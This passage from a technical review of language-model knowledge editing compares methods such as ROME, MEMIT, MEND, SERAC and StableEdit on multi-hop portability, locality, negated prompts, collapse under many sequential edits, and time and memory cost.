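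IKE loses nearly all of its advantage when a question requires one further step of reasoning. It scores 55.38, less than three points above MEMIT, even though the prompt contains the new fact. Much of the difficulty in these questions may therefore come from joining two facts, whether or not one of them is new.

### Later work on questions with several steps

In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J and tested whether the model could then answer questions that depend on them. They edited one fact in each two-step question from MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that chain several facts. When they edited the first fact at layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about that fact and 90.8% of those about the second. It correctly answered only 28.3% of the combined questions,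 compared with about 84% expected if errors on the two facts were independent. When they edited the second fact instead, it correctly answered 3.9% of the combined questions.

Their explanation is that a model recalls the two facts in order. Asked which country the tallest building in the world is in, it first identifies the building in earlier layers, then looks up the country in later ones. A new country stored at layer 5 comes too early, because the model has not yet identified the building. At layer 20, edits to the second fact worked more often (10.0%), but edits to the first fact worked only 3.3% of the time.

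In the May version, Yao and colleagues suggested that MEMIT slightly outperforms ROME on portability because it edits more layers, which gives the model more chances to use the edited fact. When He and colleagues tested this by copying each edit into six layers between 5 and 20, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the original answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became repetitive.

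A correct answer is weaker evidence that an edit reaches related facts when the edit changes the last fact in a chain. The final answer is then the new object itself, and a model can get it right by repeating what it was trained to say. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counts 1,852 such cases in one version of MQuAKE. The further-step questions of Yao and colleagues avoid this problem because their answers, such as "Ann Arbor", are not what the edit trained the model to say.

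Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the difference on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 81–89% of the questions that ended in the new object, but only about 30% of 213 questions in which the new object was an intermediate step. Before any edit, they had correctly answered 51–54% of the same chains with the original facts. ROME shows the opposite pattern, doing worst on edits to the last fact, but Shi trained all layers, including the late ones, where He and colleagues found that edits to the last fact work better.

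Shi traced the failure to the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]". The model uses that state in its middle layers to look up the second fact. After Qwen2.5 was edited by fine-tuning, the state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, compared with 23% before the edit. Shi replaced only this state with the one the unedited model has when it processes the new country's name, and accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from at most 0.28 to about 0.54.

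Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss:

$$
\left( \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} \right)^2
$$

Here $h$ is the edited model's state at a chosen layer after reading a description of the intermediate entity, and $e$ is the unedited model's state at the same layer after reading the new entity's name. A second term keeps the states for other subjects from changing. With both terms, the three models answered 62–71% of the 213 questions, more than they had with their original facts.

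Portability has since become a common measure, one of five that *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) lists, but its values vary widely between papers. AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT that restricts weight changes to directions meant to leave old facts unchanged. Its portability is 0.10–0.11 after a single edit in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), but stays around 0.4 across a series of 1,000 edits in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026). Editing more facts should not make transfer easier, so the difference must come largely from the models, questions or scoring.

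### Side effects on nearby facts

Yao and colleagues also built two harder tests of locality from CounterFact, with 804 items each. The first covers other attributes of the edited subject. If an edit makes the model say that the basketball player Grant Hill plays soccer, its answer about which country he represents should stay the same. The researchers picked an unrelated attribute from Wikidata at random and had GPT-4 turn it into a question.

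The second test puts the edited statement in front of an unrelated one. After the edit about Windows 98, the model has to complete the text "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already shown that adding the edited statement can make an edited model more likely to give the new answer.

| Method | Other attributes | Edited statement in front | Change from ordinary CounterFact locality |
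|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 12.88 | 9.48 | +8.46 |
| MEND | 73.50 | 32.96 | −60.79 |
| SERAC | 99.50 | 39.18 | −59.71 |
| T-Patcher | 91.51 | 17.56 | +9.19 |
| ROME | 78.94 | 50.35 | −43.26 |
| MEMIT | 86.78 | 60.47 | −36.70 |
| IKE | 84.13 | 66.04 | +30.47 |

FT-L changes nearly nine in ten answers about the edited subject's other attributes, and ROME changes about one in five, so Yao and colleagues overstate some methods' results when they write that the methods excel on other attributes. ROME disturbs these attributes more than it disturbs similar subjects in the ordinary test. This fits its design, because every question about Grant Hill uses nearly the same key.

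The reminder lowers scores far more, from 98.89 to 39.18 for SERAC and from 93.61 to 50.35 for ROME. IKE is the exception, and its score nearly doubles, from 35.57 to 66.04. Yao and colleagues call its performance "relatively stable" and attribute this to IKE always placing the edited fact before the question. The increase may have occurred because the researchers gave the unedited model the same lengthened text, which would have moved its answers closer to IKE's, but they do not say whether they did. If they did, SERAC's fall must come from its classifier, which finds the edited statement in the text and passes the question to the small model.

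A third test, on commonsense questions, follows 100 successive edits and so measures accumulated damage.

### What to compare the edited model with

The formula for locality compares the edited model's answers with those it gave before the edit. Many later papers instead count how often the edited model gives the dataset's answer to an unrelated question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this measure in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model judge its replies. Only about 33% agreed with the dataset's answers, compared with 51% on CounterFact, so the measure can count facts the model never knew as damage from the edit. Teacher forcing also inflated the scores. On the ZsRE questions where the model disagreed with the dataset, it still got 37.6% of the answer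 tokens right.

This criticism does not apply to the formula that Yao and colleagues published. They seem to have used it to compute their scores too, since SERAC's 99.90 on ZsRE would be hard to explain if GPT-J had needed to answer random Google queries correctly.

Another of the objections does apply. Any yes-or-no comparison hides small shifts, and Liu and colleagues propose a graded one. They take the $k$ tokens that the model considers most probable at the end of a question, before and after the edit, and measure the overlap:

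$$
\frac{|S_k(q, \theta) \cap S_k(q, \theta_e)|}{k}
$$

With $k = 1$, this is close to the 2023 formula applied to the first token of the answer.

To compare the measures, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 in one batch, with the factor that protects old memories set at values from 1.5 million down to 150. On ZsRE, the overlap for $k = 1$ fell from 82.6% to 29.4% as the protection weakened. The share of correct answer tokens, judged by the dataset's answers, stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, slightly above the unedited model's 38.5%, so this measure showed no harm from the edits.

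They then ranked ten editing methods on ZsRE and CounterFact. The average correlation between the two datasets' rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, was only 0.10 when the rankings were based on the dataset's answers and 0.82 when they were based on comparisons with the unedited model.

### Negated statements

None of the 2023 measures includes a prompt about the edited fact for which the new answer is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that this gap lets an edit score well by teaching the model a shortcut instead of the fact. An edit that teaches the model to say "English" whenever the name Danielle Darrieux appears would score well on a question about her mother tongue. It should fail on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", because "English" is the wrong continuation after the edit.

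They tested nine methods, including MEMIT but not ROME, MEND, SERAC or IKE. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also did the reverse, editing in the negated statement and testing with the plain one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the edit's target word after MEMIT edits. That word is correct only in the first column.

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
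|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

The other eight methods did much the same. Wiki-CounterFact is a clear exception to the claim by Liu and colleagues that all nine methods collapsed on all four datasets. On Llama-3, no method produced the target word after a negated prompt in more than 8.2% of Wiki-CounterFact cases.

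In a second experiment, they asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5, MEMIT's success rate was 93.4% when the model completed the statement but only 37.3% when it judged the statement, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The model usually judged the new statement false, even though it had learned to complete it.

These methods fail on negation partly because a decoder-only model processes text from left to right, so its state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit delivers the same value either way, and the model can only adjust for the negation afterwards. Unedited models may also handle negated prompts badly, but the main tables give no scores for them.

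In Yao and colleagues' test of a subject's other attributes, GPT-J kept 86.78% of its earlier answers after a MEMIT edit. If the edit had merely tied the subject's name to a new word, the model would have given that word in reply to any question about the subject. The result is for one edit, not 2,000, but it suggests that the wording of the relation also matters, at least where it comes before the subject's name.

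## Many edits at once or in sequence, and their cost in time and memory

In all the 2023 results described so far, the model held only one edit at a time. Anyone who maintains a model needs it to hold many, which can be applied in a batch or in sequence. Batch editing applies a set of edits in one operation, so the method can compute the change from all of them together. Sequential editing applies edits one after another and keeps the earlier ones, so each new edit starts from the model produced by the previous edit.

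Single-edit scores don't predict how well a method handles many edits, whether made at once or in sequence. Single-edit tests undo each edit before the next, so they miss interference between edits and the build-up of small side effects. ROME's locality on ZsRE with GPT-J was 99.19%, so an edit changed roughly one unrelated answer in 120. If each edit changed a random 0.81% of the answers, only about 44% would be unchanged after 100 edits, and almost none after 1,000. Real side effects do not add up so regularly, but the example shows that a method with a near-perfect single-edit score could still change many unrelated answers over many edits.

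### Batches and sequences in the 2023 comparison

Yao and colleagues tested four methods on batches of edits and plotted the results. MEMIT kept its reliability and generalization up to 1,000 edits, but its locality fell at that size. This fits its formula, in which each new fact adds a direction along which the weights change, making unrelated facts more likely to lie close to one of these directions. The other three methods needed too much memory for more than 100 edits. SERAC handled 100 without loss, while the performance of MEND and FT-L declined quickly as the batch grew.

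In the sequential test, SERAC and T-Patcher, which do not change the model's original weights, stayed stable. ROME still did well after 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEMIT declined less than ROME, and MEND had already dropped sharply by 10 edits.

Yao and colleagues attribute the decline to drift. Each edit moves the model further from its original state, and the methods work less well on the changed model. This explanation fits MEND best. Its editor network learned to correct the gradients of the original model, as Yang and colleagues point out in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, so its predictions do not fit a model that has changed. MEMIT has the same problem in a milder form. Its edits to lower layers alter the keys that reach the upper layers, and its stored statistics go out of date.

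Drift explains less about ROME, which computes each new value on the current model. ROME also always edits the same layer, so its edits don't change the keys at that layer. But its covariance matrix does not include the keys of earlier edits, so nothing in the formula specifically protects those edits from the next one.

### Commonsense after 100 edits

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a series of edits damages abilities unrelated to the edited facts. They made 100 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J with each method, then ran PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers per question. The answer to which the model assigns the higher probability counts as its choice, and random guessing would score about 50%.

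| Method | PIQA accuracy after 100 edits |
|---|---|
| MEND | 48.86 |
| FT-L | 49.56 |
| ROME | 52.12 |
| MEMIT | 74.62 |
| SERAC | 74.84 |
| T-Patcher | 75.03 |
| IKE | 75.33 |

The first three models do little or no better than guessing. The table has no score for the unedited model, but SERAC's 74.84 is a reasonable estimate of it, because SERAC should pass questions like these to the untouched GPT-J. MEMIT's score therefore fell very little, although MEMIT changes weights in six layers.

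PIQA detects a general breakdown but not narrower damage. T-Patcher passes it easily despite very low locality on CounterFact, probably because PIQA's questions are very different from CounterFact's statements.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of tests, including world knowledge, arithmetic and reading comprehension. On Llama-2 with seven billion parameters, most methods preserved the scores for up to about 20 sequential edits, while KN ruined the model in fewer than ten. PMET, a variant of MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. The paper is inconsistent about MEND, since the text lists it among the methods that degrade the model, but the figure captions list it among those that best preserve the model's abilities.

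### A fault in ROME's code

Part of ROME's poor record comes from its code. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied what they call disabling edits, single edits that change the weights by an unusually large amount and after which the model repeats one word over and over. They found nothing in ROME's mathematics that explains the large changes, but the released code departs from that mathematics.

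ROME's formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. In two places, the code instead uses $k_o$, the key of the bare prompt without random text in front:

$$
\Lambda_{\text{code}} = \frac{v_* - W k_o}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_o}
$$

The denominator is always positive when the same key appears on both sides, but if the two keys differ, it can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights very large.

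Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch and explained why it does harm only in some cases. On GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 12.78 for ordinary ones. In nearly all the harmful cases, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token in a decoder-only model has no earlier tokens to incorporate, and its internal representation differs greatly from those of later tokens. Only the bare key has this unusual form, because the averaged key is computed with random text before the subject. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 normally avoid the problem because their software inserts a marker before the text, but they also collapse if the marker is removed.

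The worst of these edits raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 49 to 25,909. Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity at or below 52. However, this corrected method stored only 30.59% of the new facts in these cases, because a user's question still produces the unusual bare key. As a workaround, putting random text in front of the question raised this to 100%.

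Yao and colleagues used the original ROME code and took their 100 edits from the dataset that contains these harmful cases. A single harmful edit could have lowered ROME's PIQA score to 52.12.

Even with the correction, ROME still damages the model over long sequences of edits. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J and counted an edit as successful if the model found the new answer more probable than the old one. The original code succeeded in 62.43% of cases and the corrected code in 97.92%. On neighbouring facts, where the old answer should remain more probable, the corrected code scored 59.52%, compared with 80.62% when each edit was made separately. Gupta and colleagues report that performance on other tasks still declines and call this an inherent limitation of ROME.

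### A thousand edits under ordinary question answering

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues used the corrected ROME and made 1,000 sequential edits from QAEdit. They scored the results both with teacher forcing and by ordinary question answering. These are the results for Llama-2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Reliability, earlier scoring | Reliability, question answering | Locality, question answering |
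|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.973 | 0.531 | 0.072 |
| MEND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.370 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.802 | 0.195 | 0.184 |

ROME, MEMIT and MEND also fail under the lenient scoring, so the collapse does not depend on the stricter test. Results for these methods were similar on Mistral and Llama-3. FT-M, the improved fine-tuning baseline, averaged 40.5% across the three models, but on Llama-2 it changed 93% of the unrelated answers.

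The near-zero scores for ROME contrast with the 97.92% that Gupta and colleagues reported after five times as many edits. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of success. A badly damaged model can still assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one while assigning some third word a higher probability than both. The models and datasets also differ. On CounterFact, the corrected ROME kept a reliability of 0.265 to 0.484 under the earlier scoring, depending on the model.

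Yang and colleagues then tried larger batches on Llama-3. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and got worse as the batches got smaller, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. The researchers suggest this is because FT-M minimises the total error over a batch, possibly sacrificing accuracy on individual facts, whereas MEMIT computes the change for each fact before combining them. No setting reached 30% at 1,000 edits, so MEMIT's 2023 result of stable reliability up to that number does not extend to ordinary question answering, at least on this model.

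A smaller experiment shows how the failure develops. The researchers divided 100 questions into five batches of 20, edited Llama-3 with MEMIT one batch at a time, and retested the earlier batches after each step. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell quickly as more batches were edited, and later batches succeeded less often from the start.

### What causes the collapse

Two papers from 2026 look for the cause in the accumulated change to the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, ask which part of a weight matrix the edits damage. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

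$$
W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top
$$

Each part picks out one direction $v_i$ in the input, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The strongest parts matter most. When the researchers rebuilt Llama-3's feed-forward matrices from only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 62.6% of its performance on a set of language tests. Random disturbances of equal size did great harm when they affected the strongest directions and little when they affected the weakest.

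They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3 in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general ability held at first, declined rapidly after round 10, and were almost gone by round 20. The strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their starting positions. These changes match the timing of the decline only loosely, since the overall similarity of the dominant part to the original dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing.

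An intervention provides better evidence. Their add-on, REVIVE, expresses each proposed change in terms of the original directions and deletes every component that involves a strong one:

$$
\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k} \sum_{j>k} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top
$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the size of each component, and the first $k$ directions are protected. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3, MEMIT alone scored 0.08% on the edited questions, while MEMIT with REVIVE scored 83.45%. On GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT raised the norm of one edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, from 106 to 20,947. With REVIVE, the norm rose only to 163. REVIVE limits both the direction and the size of the changes, so these results don't show whether direction matters more than size.

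Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, ask instead why some recent editors survive long sequences. They found that these editors share a step that rescales the signals from which they compute each edit. The editor keeps a running mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these signals over all edits so far, and standardises each new signal $z$:

$$
\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}
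$$

Subtracting the mean removes what all edits have in common. Without this step, the common part would push the weights in the same direction with every edit, and the effect would accumulate. The remainder is specific to each fact, so changes for unrelated facts point in nearly independent directions and interfere little. Ma and colleagues prove that the changes also stay limited in size if the distribution of the signals settles quickly enough as editing continues. They cannot check this condition directly, but their running estimates do settle. The estimates also improve with every edit, which would explain why, surprisingly, later edits work better when the earlier ones have already been made.

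Some of their experiments support this account better than others. On GPT-J, successive changes were almost at right angles to each other with the standardising step, and far from right angles without it. But in another test, on Mistral, removing the step cut the score on edited questions from 78.90 to 39.13, almost identical to the unedited model's 39.14. Scores on rephrasings and unrelated questions also returned almost exactly to their original values. The editor had stopped changing the model but had not broken it, so this result is weak evidence about how collapse happens.

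The two explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with where the changes fall, and Ma and colleagues with whether they pile up.

### How far newer methods scale

Ma and colleagues built their editor, StableEdit, on an earlier one, UltraEdit. StableEdit first makes a few practice edits to get good running estimates, and also corrects for correlations between the components of the signal. The table shows scores on the edited questions after about 20,000 edits in steps of 100. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and AlphaEdit is MEMIT's successor.

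| Method | ZsRE, Llama-3 | ZsRE, Mistral | FEVER, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.76 | 44.46 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.10 | 0.00 | 6.39 |
| UltraEdit | 90.07 | 85.30 | 95.39 |
| StableEdit | 90.61 | 87.39 | 97.89 |

AlphaEdit's results show that it is risky to judge stability from one model and dataset. UltraEdit and StableEdit remain stable in all three columns. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of changes to Wikidata, StableEdit still scored between 71.47 and 74.54 on three models, and UltraEdit between 66.46 and 71.78. Ma and colleagues also ran sequences of up to two million edits.

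Such numbers would have been unachievable in 2023, when ROME failed before 100 edits. But they do not show that a user would get the right answer as often. An unedited Mistral already scores 44.46 on the ZsRE edits, which suggests that the scoring gives partial credit for matching tokens. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test REVIVE with the newer evaluation methods. On CounterFact, MEMIT with REVIVE still did considerable harm to neighbouring facts. The score for those facts on Llama-3 fell from 89.73 before editing to 62.17 after 10,000 edits.

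### Time, preparation and memory

Yao and colleagues timed ten CounterFact edits on GPT-J, using two V100 graphics cards. They measured the time from receiving the facts to having the edited model ready, which excludes the long preparation some methods need.

| Method | Seconds for ten edits | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.51 | Over 7 hours of training |
| CaliNET | 1.88 | None |
| KE | 2.20 | Training |
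| SERAC | 5.31 | Over 36 hours of training |
| FT-L | 35.94 | None |
| MEMIT | 143.2 | Covariance statistics |
| ROME | 147.2 | Covariance statistics |
| KN | 225.43 | None |
| T-Patcher | 1,864.74 | None |

The covariance statistics can take hours to days, according to Yao and colleagues, but they give no exact figure.

MEND takes about 0.05 seconds per edit and ROME takes 14.7, so MEND should make up for its seven hours of training after roughly 1,700 edits, not counting ROME's own preparation. With the ZsRE timings, where ROME is slower, the figure is about 1,400. Counting ROME's preparation would lower both figures, and if computing ROME's statistics took as long as training MEND, MEND would be ahead from the first edit.

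MEND cannot make 1,700 edits to one model, though, because its performance drops sharply by the tenth edit in a sequence. It therefore saves time only for someone who edits many separate copies of the same original model. For a single model that needs continual correction, SERAC and T-Patcher are more relevant because both stayed stable. T-Patcher takes about three minutes per edit, so 1,000 edits would take 52 hours. SERAC takes 36 hours to train, so it saves time over T-Patcher after about 700 edits.

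The timings also leave out the computation needed to answer questions after editing. SERAC has to search its memory for each question, and IKE, which is missing from the timing table, lengthens every prompt. Ma and colleagues argue that methods with an external memory become slower and larger as edits accumulate, while a model with edited weights stays the same size.

Most methods used similar amounts of graphics memory, but MEND needed more than 60 GB for training, nearly the full capacity of two 32 GB V100 cards. Training also added to SERAC's memory use.

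Newer editors have cut the time per edit. On Llama-3, Ma and colleagues measured 6.02 seconds for AlphaEdit, 0.10 for StableEdit and 0.07 for UltraEdit. They measured 1.12 seconds for MEND, over 20 times the figure in the 2023 paper, so times from the two papers are not directly comparable.
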